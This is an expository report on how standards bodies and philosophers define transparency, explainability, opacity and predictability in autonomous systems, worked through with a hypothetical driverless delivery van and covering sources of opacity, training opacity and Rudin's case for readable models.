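# Explainability, Opacity and Interconnection in Autonomous Systems

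## Autonomous systems and the words used for understanding them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions itself in response to input, with varying degrees of human intervention. Driverless cars and care robots are autonomous systems, and so are programs with no body, such as chatbots and software that recommends whether a bank should grant a loan. People who build, regulate or live alongside these systems often want to know why a system acted as it did, or what it will do next. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers use the words transparency, explainability, interpretability, opacity and predictability to describe how far this is possible. They do not all use these words in the same way, and several official bodies have published definitions that contradict one another.

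The opening definition comes from IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems that the engineering association IEEE (2022) approved in December 2021 and published the following March. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who helped write the draft standard, present its definitions in *IEEE P7001*. The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines autonomy more narrowly. Under its definition, a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control or oversight. Hardly any vehicle on the road would qualify, since a car that drives itself to an address somebody else chose counts only as automated. The broader IEEE definition is more useful here because people already struggle to understand systems that fall well short of the ISO/IEC definition.

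### A delivery vehicle and its components

A small driverless van that carries parcels around a town is an example of an autonomous system. It has five components, which are parts with their own inputs, outputs and internal state. A part's state is whatever it stores that affects its later outputs.

The detector is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure tunes on examples until the outputs are mostly right. It takes a camera image and produces a list of objects, each with a label, a position and a confidence score. The tracker compares successive lists and links detections that seem to belong to the same object, so its state is a set of tracks, each with a position and a speed. The planner uses rules that engineers wrote by hand to turn the tracks and the route into a path and a target speed. The motor controller converts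 those targets into motor torque and brake pressure, and measures the resulting speed. A radio link carries video and status messages to remote staff and brings their commands back.

Two components are linked when the output or state of one affects the other. Most links in the van are wires or messages, but some act through the van's movement on the road. When the controller brakes hard, the nose of the van dips, the camera tilts, and the detector receives a different image. A system's interconnection is the pattern of all its links. Coupling is how strongly and how quickly a change in one component affects another. The brakes and the camera are tightly coupled, while the remote staff and the motor are loosely coupled because a command may take seconds to arrive.

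Outside vehicles, the components are increasingly language models and AI agents. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, answer questions and produce code. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as running code or sending a message, and using the results to choose the next one. These programs are now usually built around a language model. ISO/IEC's vocabulary defines "AI agent" more broadly, as any automated entity that senses its environment and acts to achieve its goals, which would include the van.

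### Four official vocabularies

IEEE 7001 is a voluntary standard, and IEEE lists vehicles with automated driving, care robots, medical recommender systems and chatbots among the systems it covers. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* is a convenient source for the trust-related terms in ISO/IEC 22989, since the committee behind the standard uses the page to compare the wording of its documents. The third vocabulary is in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter on terms in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency. NIST is now revising the framework. The deletions that the White House requested in July 2025 concern misinformation, diversity and climate change and do not affect these definitions, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

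Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. It requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Makers must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and any means it has of providing information that helps explain its output.

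Article 13 does not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported at the end of July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was in force and had delayed many of the high-risk duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Even then, Article 13 will not directly bind the maker of an ordinary road vehicle, because the Act leaves type-approved vehicles to their own legislation. This report uses the article below as a definition to test on the van.

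| Term | IEEE 7001, draft wording in Winfield and colleagues | ISO/IEC 22989, wording in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | NIST framework | AI Act, Article 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transfer of honest information, relevant to the causes of behaviour, in a form meaningful to the person who receives it | "appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders" | How far information about a system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it | Operation clear enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately |
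| Explainability | How far internal state and decision-making are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders" | Ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way humans can understand | "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" | No definition |
| Interpretability | No definition | No definition | "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes" | No definition, though deployers must be able to "interpret" the output |
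| Predictability | No definition | Property that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output" | No definition | No definition |

### Where the definitions conflict

The definitions disagree most plainly about how transparency and explainability relate. For Winfield and colleagues, explainability is the subset of transparency that non-experts can use. NIST calls the two "distinct characteristics that support each other", and ISO/IEC 22989 gives them separate entries. Suppose the van's maker keeps its code, test results and training data secret, but a screen on the van gives a true, plain-language reason for every manoeuvre. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the van is explainable but not very transparent. Under the IEEE definitions, that combination is impossible because the reason on the screen counts as transparency. All the definitions allow for the reverse case, in which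 the maker publishes every weight in the detector and experts gain something but the general public gains nothing.

IEEE and ISO/IEC also differ on what transparency requires. Under IEEE's definition, the information must be honest, bear on the causes of the behaviour and be meaningful to its recipient. The ISO/IEC definition has none of these conditions. Its notes list features, limitations, design choices and data sources as suitable information, most of which a maker could write down before the van left the factory. Winfield and colleagues, who drafted the IEEE definition, leave open whether a system is still transparent when people can examine every part of it but cannot make sense of its emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole that does not show in any part studied alone. They had deep neural networks in mind, but the question applies to any system with many links.

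A third conflict could easily mislead somebody who moves between documents, because ISO/IEC and NIST very nearly swap the meanings of "explainability" and "interpretability". A note to the ISO/IEC entry on explainability gives its purpose as answering the question "Why?". NIST assigns "why" to interpretability, "how" to explainability and "what happened" to transparency. A 2020 ISO/IEC report on software testing, also quoted on the page from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, defines interpretability as the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works, which is close to what NIST means by explainability.

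Sources disagree about whether interpretability needs its own label. NIST (2021) argued from experimental psychology that interpretability and explainability are distinct requirements for machine-learning systems. ITI (2022), a technology trade association, observed that people often use the terms interchangeably and adopted the ISO/IEC definition of explainability for consistency. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses explainability as the umbrella term. It defines explainability as what lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, whereas the 2022 vocabulary referred only to humans in general.

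Predictability gets much less attention. Of the four texts, only ISO/IEC 22989 has an entry for it, adapted from an earlier document's entry about assumptions on how a system processes personal data. Usefully, the ISO/IEC 22989 entry does not mention inner workings. A neighbour who has watched the van go past every morning for a year may hold reliable assumptions about it without knowing that it contains a tracker.

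### One stop in the road

Suppose that one evening a sheet of plastic blows off a building site in front of the van, which brakes and stops in the middle of the street. For about a second, the detector labels the plastic a pedestrian with moderate confidence, and the tracker opens a track heading into the lane. A rule in the planner requires a stop for any pedestrian whose path crosses the lane, so the controller brakes. Another rule keeps the van there until remote staff confirm that the road is clear. The radio signal is weak, so the message "Pedestrian ahead" takes four minutes to reach their screen. A log in the van records every component's output, but the driver of the car behind receives no information.

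Under the IEEE wording, the stop was not explainable to the driver behind, who is the kind of non-expert the definition concerns. It was largely transparent to an accident investigator, since the log contains honest information about the causes in a form she can read. The message to the staff is harder to classify, because there was no pedestrian and Winfield and colleagues count only information that is neither false nor deceptive. The message "The detector reported a pedestrian" would have met that condition.

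The stop arguably meets the ISO/IEC definition of explainability, which is less strict. The message identifies the factor that produced the stop in words anyone can understand, and under the note to the entry, an explanation need not show that the action was the best one. Whether the stop was transparent depends on documentation. A manual listing plastic sheeting among the known causes of false detections would help to satisfy the definition of transparency, even though it was not written about this stop.

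Only some of NIST's questions can be fully answered here. The log records what happened. The van stopped as a precaution in case somebody was there, which is a clear enough answer to why it happened, in the sense of what the stop means to the people handling it. An engineer can explain part of how it happened by following the chain from the label "pedestrian" to the brakes, but the log records only the result of the step from pixels to label.

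Article 13 requires that the deployer, here the delivery company, can interpret the output and act on it, but not that the driver behind can. The requirement is plausibly met if the instructions tell the company's staff what the message means, how often it is wrong and that they should check the video before releasing the van.

How predictable a system is depends on which output is being predicted. Staff could safely assume that the van would stop for anything the detector labelled a pedestrian, but nobody could have confidently predicted that the detector would label this sheet of plastic a pedestrian, or that the stop would last four minutes.

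### Explainable to whom, and about what

Much of this disagreement comes from definitions that implicitly fix the audience and the question. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, a seminar report edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), contains a definition that leaves both open. Its example is a car navigation system that receives a radio message about an accident on the motorway and directs the driver off before it and back on at the next junction. The same information would explain the detour to an engineer as a complete message log and to most drivers as a warning symbol on the map.

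The working group behind the example defined an explanation accordingly. A representation E of some information explains a matter X to a target group G if, and only if, processing E makes any representative member of G understand X. A system is explainable by a means M, with respect to X and G, if M can produce such an E. The means might be the system itself, another program or a human expert. The group admits that its definition depends on what "understand" means, which it leaves to psychologists. Even so, the definition shows that the question "is the van explainable?" is incomplete, because it doesn't specify what is to be explained or to whom.

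The rest of this report uses four terms in the following senses. Transparency is the degree to which a system or its makers give a particular person true, relevant and usable information about the causes of the system's behaviour. Explainability is the degree to which the reasons for that behaviour can be put in a form that a particular person understands. Opacity is the presence of a barrier that keeps a particular person from knowing or understanding how the system works, though philosophers disagree about which barriers matter. Predictability is how accurately someone can forecast the system's behaviour at a stated level of detail and over a stated period.

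### Two claims

These senses make it possible to test two claims that engineers and philosophers often make about autonomous systems. One is that explainability and opacity are matters of degree. Official wording differs on this. IEEE and NIST write of an "extent" and the 2020 testing report of a "level", while ISO/IEC 22989 treats explainability as a property, which a system might simply have or lack. Even if both are matters of degree, a single scale may not be enough to compare systems. IEEE 7001 rates a system separately for each of five groups of people, and a good rating for one group implies nothing about the others. If the investigator finds the van easier to understand than another vehicle, and the driver behind finds it harder, no single scale can rank the two vehicles.

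The other claim is that interconnection makes behaviour harder to predict. In a typical version, Greenyer and colleagues write that systems joining software to physical machinery are becoming harder to comprehend, partly because the software is distributed and runs concurrently, and partly because cars, factory modules and electricity suppliers keep joining and leaving the network. They also blame complex physical processes and software that learns, neither of which requires many links. They use "comprehend" for everything from knowing why a system failed to knowing how it will respond to a future input, so evidence about one may not be evidence about the other. The standards offer little help. According to IEEE's description, IEEE 7001 covers how the subsystems inside one system interact but not the transparency of one system to another, so it does not cover two vans negotiating a narrow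 street.

The stop on the windy evening seems to support the claim, because the need for a radio confirmation made the length of the stop depend on signal strength. But another link makes the van more predictable. The motor controller receives the measured speed of the wheels and corrects for any error, so the van holds close to 20 kilometres an hour uphill or downhill, empty or full. Without that link, its speed would vary with the slope and the load, and the parcels' arrival time would be harder to forecast.

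## What makes a system opaque, and to whom

Suppose an autonomous van stops because its detector has labelled a sheet of plastic a pedestrian. An engineer with every weight in the detector still cannot explain the label, while the driver stuck behind the van doesn't know why it stopped because nobody has told him. The van is opaque to both, but for different reasons. Philosophers have tried to define what such barriers to understanding have in common and to sort them by cause, because a measure that removes one may leave another in place.

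### Opacity as missing knowledge

Much of the later work starts from a definition that Humphreys (2009) gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the steps that matter for knowing how the result came about. The process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

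Ordinary epistemic opacity can disappear quickly. The van would become less opaque to the driver if he read its log. Humphreys saw essential opacity in computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. The arithmetic that turns the detector's image into a label is similar. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out that this impossibility is practical and depends on limits of time, money and computing power. Even essential opacity need not be permanent. Humphreys accepted that a simulation would lose it if mathematicians found exact solutions to its equations.

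In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) poses a dilemma about the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". If the elements of the van's stop are large, such as the output of each component, an accident investigator can read them all in the log, so the stop was not opaque to her. If they are single multiplications inside the detector, she cannot know them all, but it is doubtful that all of them are relevant.

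Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Including understanding helps with the case of the plastic sheet, because someone who lived long enough to check every multiplication would know that the detector had calculated correctly but might still not understand why it identified the plastic as a person.

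### Secrecy, skill and scale

Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) sorts opacity by its source. Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* lists Burrell's three kinds as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the way algorithms operate at the scale of their application. The third kind arises because the mathematics involves far more dimensions than people can reason about. All three can affect the van at once. The maker may keep the detector's weights secret, the driver behind could not read them anyway, and an engineer who can read them still cannot explain the detector's output from millions of numbers.

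Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, leaves out secrecy and illiteracy and looks only at what puzzles skilled people. She divides their knowledge of a program into three levels:

- Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm, meaning the rules that turn an input into an output.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened when the code ran on a particular machine with particular data.

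Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. A programmer may know that the planner stops for pedestrians without knowing how its code brings this about. The code may also contain kludges, quick fixes that work for no principled reason, and enough of them can make the real algorithm differ from the documented one. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, calculated the same quantity with two standard software packages and found coding errors that other cosmologists had missed. Other faults arise outside the code. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope hanging from a high-altitude balloon, and people can detect this only if they know about that particular run.

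The detector shows that a system can be transparent at one level and opaque at another. Its makers know the training algorithm, and with enough patience they could trace how each artificial neuron responded to the plastic, but they would still not know the rule the network had learned. Creel uses cases like this to argue against Humphreys's earlier suggestion that a process would become transparent if a human could examine it step by step. Following one path through a program does not show how all the steps work together, or how much each contributed.

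### Eight sources and their remedies

*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) gives a longer list of eight sources in three groups and suggests remedies for each. Architectural sources lie in the structure of the system. Analytical sources are gaps in the skills, tools or resources of the people studying it. Socio-technical sources lie in how people organise their work around it. The examples in the table are imaginary faults in the van.

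| Group | Source | Example in the van | Remedies in Mann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural | Complexity | The planner has thousands of interacting rules, including kludges | Simpler code, or explanations that pick out the relevant part |
| Architectural | Foreign representation | The detector responds to pixel patterns that match no human concept | Translating the patterns into human concepts, coining new concepts, or using a model that people can read from the start |
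| Analytical | Missing skills and background knowledge | The remote staff cannot read the tracker's log | Education, explanations suited to the audience, or relying on experts |
| Analytical | Missing tools | No program can replay the tracks on top of the video | Building the tool |
| Analytical | Lacking resources | Running a year of video through the detector again costs too much | More computing power, or a cheaper method |
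| Socio-technical | Epistemic dependence | The planner's programmers rely on a tracker from another team and cannot judge its quality | Collaboration between experts, and institutions that deserve trust |
| Socio-technical | Lost knowledge | The engineer who tuned the motor controller retired and left no notes | Reverse engineering, replacement, or better documentation in the first place |
| Socio-technical | Intentional concealment | The supplier of the radio link keeps its software secret | Laws, open-source software, reverse engineering or whistle-blowing |

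The source of the opacity largely determines what will help. If a court made the radio supplier publish its software, an expert might find out why some messages arrive late. Publishing the detector's weights would not help the van's own engineers, who already have them. Disclosure can even make matters worse, because a vast quantity of surrounding information can obscure the part that matters, as Mann and colleagues note. A driver who complained and received a terabyte of logs from the company would have all the information but still no explanation.

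*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) divides the remedies along similar lines. It distinguishes "accidental" opacity, which comes from poor communication or badly chosen incentives, from the "per se" opacity of complex models. On this view, better documentation can often fix the first, while institutions have to manage the second through oversight and explanations suited to each role. The division is a little too neat, because engineers can sometimes simplify a complex planner. But outsiders can hardly simplify code they have never seen, so disclosure may have to come first even where it is not enough.

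Mann and colleagues suggest a workflow for finding the source of a system's opacity. The first step is to ask whether somebody is concealing the system, and the second is whether relevant experts find it opaque. If experts don't, the likely cause is that laypeople lack skills, knowledge or tools. If experts do, the cause is something that affects them too, such as complexity or foreign representation.

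The driver behind the van does not know why he is waiting because he has no access to the delivery company's log, which records the reason. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this "shallow" opacity, meaning that an institution can find out the reasons for a decision while the person it affects cannot. A message on the back of the van would fix most of it. A message would not answer the engineer's question about the plastic, because that opacity also comes from complexity and foreign representation.

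However, the workflow mentions missing tools only as a problem for laypeople, but an expert also needs a program to replay the tracks. Without one, she might blame complexity and start rewriting the tracker when she only needed a viewer. Mann and colleagues present their list as a starting point and have not yet validated it with practitioners.

Whether foreign representation is a separate source of opacity is also debatable. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, proposes adding one property to a model that everybody finds transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. He usually starts with a small decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. A tree that asks about mass, the product of volume and density, remains easy to follow, so compound variables are not enough to make a model opaque. A tree with a million questions is impossible to follow, so Søgaard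 concludes that size is sufficient to make a model's predictions opaque. He reports finding no small model in the literature with this problem.

If he is right, the remedy is a smaller, somewhat less accurate model that imitates the large one. It would have to be much smaller, since removing 95% of the weights from a network with a million still leaves 50,000. But people already have the concept of mass, whereas Mann and colleagues are concerned about patterns that nobody has a word for. Søgaard also mentions clustering programs, which sort data into groups that need not match anything in the world. Researchers generally count these programs as transparent, but people understand the sorting procedure, not necessarily what the members of a group have in common.

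### What designers cannot know in advance

All the barriers so far concern a system that already exists. Héder (2020), in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, argues that autonomous systems are also opaque to their designers at design time. A human driver can judge each situation as it arises, but the makers of a driverless car have to decide in advance how it will respond, and they can foresee only some of the situations it will meet.

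His main example is a thought experiment in which a maker tests and releases a bright yellow driverless car, then builds another that is identical except that it is pale grey. In streets full of pedestrians, the grey car drives fewer hours without an accident because people do not see it as easily. Both cars have the same software, computer and chassis designs. Héder concludes that designers cannot know beforehand which physical details will matter.

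He gives other reasons for the gap. A computer slows itself down when it gets hot, so a car may recognise the same scene better on a cool day. Engineers can guarantee a minimum response speed, but they cannot predict how far the car will exceed it at any moment. A mathematical proof that the software is safe holds only while the hardware works properly, and the software may steer the car somewhere that damages the hardware. People also add uncertainty, since a pedestrian may jump in the direction the car swerves.

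These examples show that designers cannot be sure their list of relevant factors is complete, not that they cannot know what belongs on it. A designer who had read about road safety might well have thought of paint. The grey car case is mainly a failure to predict, which experience can correct. Once somebody notices that grey cars hit more people, anyone can easily understand the explanation. In the plastic sheet case, the event is over and the log is complete, but the engineers still cannot explain the label. Héder uses "opacity" for both problems.

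His remedy, testing systems with people to see which ones they feel they can predict, suits that problem. However, people can feel able to predict a system and still predict it wrongly. The neighbour who has watched the van every morning for a year might feel very sure of what it will do, but be wrong on the first windy evening.

### Whether training has to be opaque

The detector's rules were produced by training, not written by its designers, and the training process is a further barrier to the designers' understanding. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish prediction opacity, which is not knowing what patterns a trained network uses, from learning opacity, which is not understanding how its weights changed during training. They argue that learning opacity persists even for researchers with full access.

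In the common form of training that they discuss, the program shows the network an example, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. For a single weight wᵢ, the rule is:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε × ∂L/∂wᵢ

Here L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer was. ∂L/∂wᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes as wᵢ increases, and ε, the learning rate, sets the step size. The rule is short, but Stein and Raidl find three properties of the process that make its results hard to understand.

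**Sensitivity to starting values.** Engineers draw a neural network's first weights at random from a probability distribution they choose. In 2010, Glorot and Bengio found that changing only the parameters of this distribution altered the error on new images by up to about 12%. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues found that the same network could learn successfully from one starting distribution and fail to converge from another.

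**Feedback.** The value of ∂L/∂wᵢ depends on all the current weights, so each adjustment to one weight can affect the next adjustment of every other. This makes it hard to find a useful formula for how the weights develop, so researchers run experiments and generalise from the results. This approach has the usual problems of statistics, including biased experiments and findings that nobody can reproduce.

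A network's behavior depends on which examples it is trained on and in what order. Bengio and colleagues trained a network on simple shapes such as squares and circles before more varied ones, and its later performance depended on when they switched. Koh and Liang reversed a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images by making a change to one training image that was too slight for people to see.

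Because networks are sensitive to their starting values and data, researchers lack what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding, the ability to control a result and to anticipate its general character without exact calculation. All three properties are fundamental to how networks learn, so removing them would fundamentally change the learning. The paper concludes that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", and that looking for ways to reduce opacity, other than building interpretable algorithms from the outset, "might be a pipe dream".

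The evidence in the paper gives some reason to doubt this. Glorot and Bengio found that certain starting distributions push many neurons into a range where their output hardly changes, so the weights feeding them hardly change either. This largely explains why the starting distribution matters so much. Researchers then understood the sensitivity better even though it remained, which suggests that opacity can shrink while the property causing it persists.

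Opacity also depends on the level of detail. Ecologists cannot write a formula for the fate of every fox and rabbit, but they can write equations for the sizes of the two populations. Stein and Raidl suggest that describing training more coarsely may be a promising approach. If so, the opacity might be irreducible for individual weights but not for questions about how fast a network learns or what kind of errors it makes. To their knowledge, nobody has tested whether explanations of training still hold when the data change, so they leave open whether general explanations are possible.

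A system can learn from one example at a time without being opaque in this way. Søgaard mentions ID5R, a program that updates a decision tree with each new example but always produces the same tree, whatever order the examples come in. He considers the training of ordinary neural networks opaque, even when they have only two weights, because the result can depend on an order that nobody recorded. ID5R does not train neural networks, so it cannot help the van's engineers, but it fits the view that avoiding the opacity would require a different learning method.

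Researchers with full access to a network can record its starting weights exactly, repeat the training with one change and compare the results, which meteorologists cannot do with the weather. But they often cannot predict the result without running the training. Sensitivity to small changes can limit prediction in this way even when the equations are simple enough for anyone to understand. Stein and Raidl make a good case that this limit will last as long as networks use the current learning rule, but they do not show that explanations after the fact must always fail.

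### A property of the system or of the observer

Stein and Raidl write that learning opacity originates in the structure of machine learning, not in cognitive limitation. But their definition of pragmatic understanding refers to what a scientist can anticipate without exact calculation, and a being that could run the whole training in its head would have no difficulty anticipating the result. Learning opacity therefore seems to depend on both the structure of the process and the abilities of the person.

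Facchini and Termine argue against treating opacity as an intrinsic property of a system. Computer scientists usually call deep neural networks opaque and decision trees transparent. But according to Facchini and Termine, researchers who study human vision regard the networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because a network shows how something built like a brain could produce sight. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a network and a decision tree equally opaque, since neither reveals the mechanism.

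However, the computer scientist wants to know how the model works, while the biologist wants to know what they can learn from it about a disease. Because they are asking different questions, their disagreement does not refute the claim by Mann and colleagues that a deep network is objectively more opaque than a system of hand-written rules. A fairer test would keep the system and the question the same and change only the person.

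Suppose an engineer and the driver behind the van both ask why it stood still for four minutes. The engineer reads the log and traces the wait to the delayed radio message. The van is transparent to her on this point but opaque to the driver, so opacity cannot depend on the van alone.

Now suppose the driver and the engineer both ask why the detector reported a pedestrian. The driver says it is obvious, because the plastic was flapping like a coat, and the engineer says she does not know. This time the layperson calls the system transparent and the expert calls it opaque, but they are not equally right. The driver has made a guess, and nobody will know whether it is correct until somebody tests the detector on other flapping objects. Opacity depends on who the observer is, but not on the observer's opinion. Similarly, a shelf may be out of reach for a child but not for an adult, and both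 are matters of fact.

Calling a system opaque without saying to whom can still make sense. Beisbart suggests that it means opaque to a human, or a scientist, with average abilities. On that reading, the detector's arithmetic is opaque without qualification, since no expert could survey it all, but the four-minute wait is opaque only to people who lack the log or the skill to read it. This does not settle whether such comparisons could place every system on a single scale.

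An update can also make a system opaque to people who understood it before. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes what happens when a system that seems the same gives a different output for the same input after an update. Suppose the van's makers retrain the detector, and on Monday the van drives past a sheet of plastic that would have stopped it on Friday. The remote staff are as skilled and experienced as before, but they can no longer explain the van's behavior. An engineer who has compared the two versions may be able to explain it to them.

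## Whether explainability is a matter of degree, and on how many scales

An engineer who has compared the old and new versions of the van's detector understands its behaviour better than the remote staff do, though not completely. This difference in understanding suggests that explainability comes in degrees. It does not show that every system can be ranked on a single scale, and one prominent critic thinks that the most important difference between systems is one of kind rather than degree.

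### The argument for a continuum

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) discusses algorithms that decide on bail, jobs and insurance, and defines opacity as a matter of degree. A system is opaque to a person to the extent that this person "is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes", and transparent to the extent that they are. Vaassen notes that this account of transparency focuses on explainability.

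On this view, one thing causally explains another if the second, or its probability, changes when the first is changed and the other causes are held fixed. Weak references explain why an applicant did not get a job if better references would have improved the applicant's chances, with the rest of the application unchanged. Understanding the explanation means knowing the cause and how the outcome varies with it, but does not require knowing the mechanism. For example, most people know what a volume switch does to the sound without knowing any electronics.

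The argument for a continuum is that people can understand the causes of more or fewer outcomes, in more or less detail and with more or less effort, so transparency to a person has degrees. The van's staff know why it stops at red lights but not why it stopped for a sheet of plastic. They may also know some causes of a single outcome and miss others, such as the weak radio signal that made the stop last four minutes. Vaassen gives both kinds of partial knowledge as reasons for treating transparency as a matter of degree. Beisbart's definition of opacity adds effort, because it refers to how difficult people find it to understand a method. One person may understand the stop after a glance at a screen, and another only after a week with the logs.

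I think most people would accept each premise, but the conclusion is weaker than it looks.

 

More information does not always bring more transparency, as with the driver's terabyte of logs. The premises also concern separate quantities that have no common scale. If the staff know one cause of each of a hundred stops, and an accident investigator knows every cause of a single stop, the argument gives no way to tell whether the van is more transparent to the staff or to the investigator.

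### Hard cases for the usual ranking

Textbook comparisons usually rank hand-written rules as the most explainable, followed by decision trees, ensembles (which combine the votes of many models) and deep neural networks. Facchini and Termine call the thinking behind this ranking the "received view". Its supporters count rules and small trees as transparent because a person can explain each part and work through the whole model by hand. But ranking models by type leaves out their size, and Facchini and Termine say complexity depends on both size and format, meaning the type of elements a system contains and how they are related.

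A version of the van's planner could decide whether to brake by using a decision tree with 4,999 yes-or-no questions about forty measurements and 5,000 endpoints marked "brake" or "don't brake". If the tree were balanced, each decision would take only 12 or 13 questions, such as "Is the object closer than 14 metres?", and a passenger could follow them easily.

Another version uses a network with ten neurons and two inputs, the distance to the nearest object and the van's speed. Each neuron calculates a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs it, or outputs zero if the sum is negative. The network then calculates a weighted sum of the ten outputs, and the van brakes if the total is high enough. To follow one decision, a person has to do arithmetic with 41 numbers, and the intermediate results may not mean anything.

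However, an engineer can plot everything the small network does on one chart of distance against speed. The ten neurons divide the chart into at most 56 areas, and within each area at most one straight line separates braking from not braking. She can find out whether the van ever fails to brake for an object closer than five metres by looking at one strip of the chart, whereas with the tree she would have to check thousands of endpoints. The network is therefore easier to explain to an inspector who asks about every stop, even though the tree is easier to explain to a passenger who asks about one.

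A short program can also be hard to explain if nobody knows the reasons for its design. Suppose the van's motor controller has twelve lines of code, one of which multiplies the measured wheel speed by 0.83 in cold weather. The engineer who wrote it has retired and left no notes. Any programmer can work out how the output varies with the inputs, so the controller is highly transparent under Vaassen's definition. But nobody knows why the number is 0.83, or whether it will still be right when the company changes the tyres.

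Facchini and Termine treat the training data, the training procedure and the finished model as separate things that can each be opaque. One maker might publish a small decision tree but keep its training data secret, so people could read the model without being able to check what it learned from. Another might publish the data behind an enormous network, which people could inspect even though the network itself is too large to read.

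### A partial order

These cases fit a partial order, in which only some pairs of items can be ranked. One system ranks above another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The table compares four of the van's real or imagined components from the point of view of an engineer with full access.

| Component | Following one decision | Describing all its behaviour | Knowing why it has the rule it has |
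|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-line controller | Easy | Easy | Not possible, since no record survives |
| Tree with 9,999 nodes | Easy | Hard | Partly possible from training records |
| Network with ten neurons | Moderately hard | Easy | Partly possible from training records |
| Detector, a deep network | Hard | Hard | Partly possible from training records |

The detector ranks below both the tree and the small network, so the usual ranking is right about those pairs. But the tree and the small network cannot be ranked against each other, and neither can the controller and the detector. A different observer would add more columns. A numerical score could rank all four, but the order would depend largely on the choice of weights.

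Large systems often do badly in several respects, so the usual ranking works as a rule of thumb. It is least reliable for unusual systems and for comparisons between systems that do well in different respects.

### Where law needs a line

A court or a certification body usually has to decide whether a system passes. Vaassen quotes the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which stated that "a certain degree of transparency should be required for high-risk AI systems". The law can set a threshold on a graded property, as it does for alcohol in drivers' blood. If systems are only partially ordered, a regulator can still set a minimum for each respect that matters, without ranking the systems that pass.

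Setting the minimum is harder. Vaassen argues that the people a decision affects need to know which factors count so that they can plan their lives. An applicant should be able to find out before applying that unconvincing references would lead to a rejection. This standard is no stricter than the one people apply to human committees, whose reports do not describe what happens in their members' brains. Applicants must be able to learn how the outcome depends on things they can change, but nobody has to read the algorithm's weights.

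The same minimum would not be enough for an investigator who has to establish whether a van will repeat a dangerous mistake. She may need to know about causes that no pedestrian or passenger could influence.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes models that people can read from opaque models that are explained afterwards. She rejects the idea that readable and opaque models simply lie at different points on a scale.

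The added explanation is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the reader may not know which cases those are. Even when the two models agree, they may reach the same answer for different reasons. Better fidelity, meaning a closer match between the explanation and what actually caused the behaviour, reduces these errors, but the reader still has only an imitation. By contrast, an engineer who reads the planner's rule about pedestrians is reading the actual rule that makes the van stop.

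Rudin also disputes that a model must be opaque to be accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A short list of rules based on age, sex and number of previous crimes predicted new arrests in Florida data about as accurately as COMPAS did. For high-stakes decisions, she therefore wants developers to use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones.

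One reply is that people cannot take in a large readable model without simplifying it. An engineer who wants to understand all 9,999 nodes of the tree will need a summary, which is also an imitation. Rudin could answer that the engineer can check the summary against the tree. But engineers can test explanations of opaque models too. If somebody suggests that the detector mistook the plastic for a person because it was upright, engineers can show the detector the same sheet lying flat. Such tests cover only the images they try, whereas reading the tree could in principle cover every case. This is a real advantage, although the tree's size makes it harder to use.

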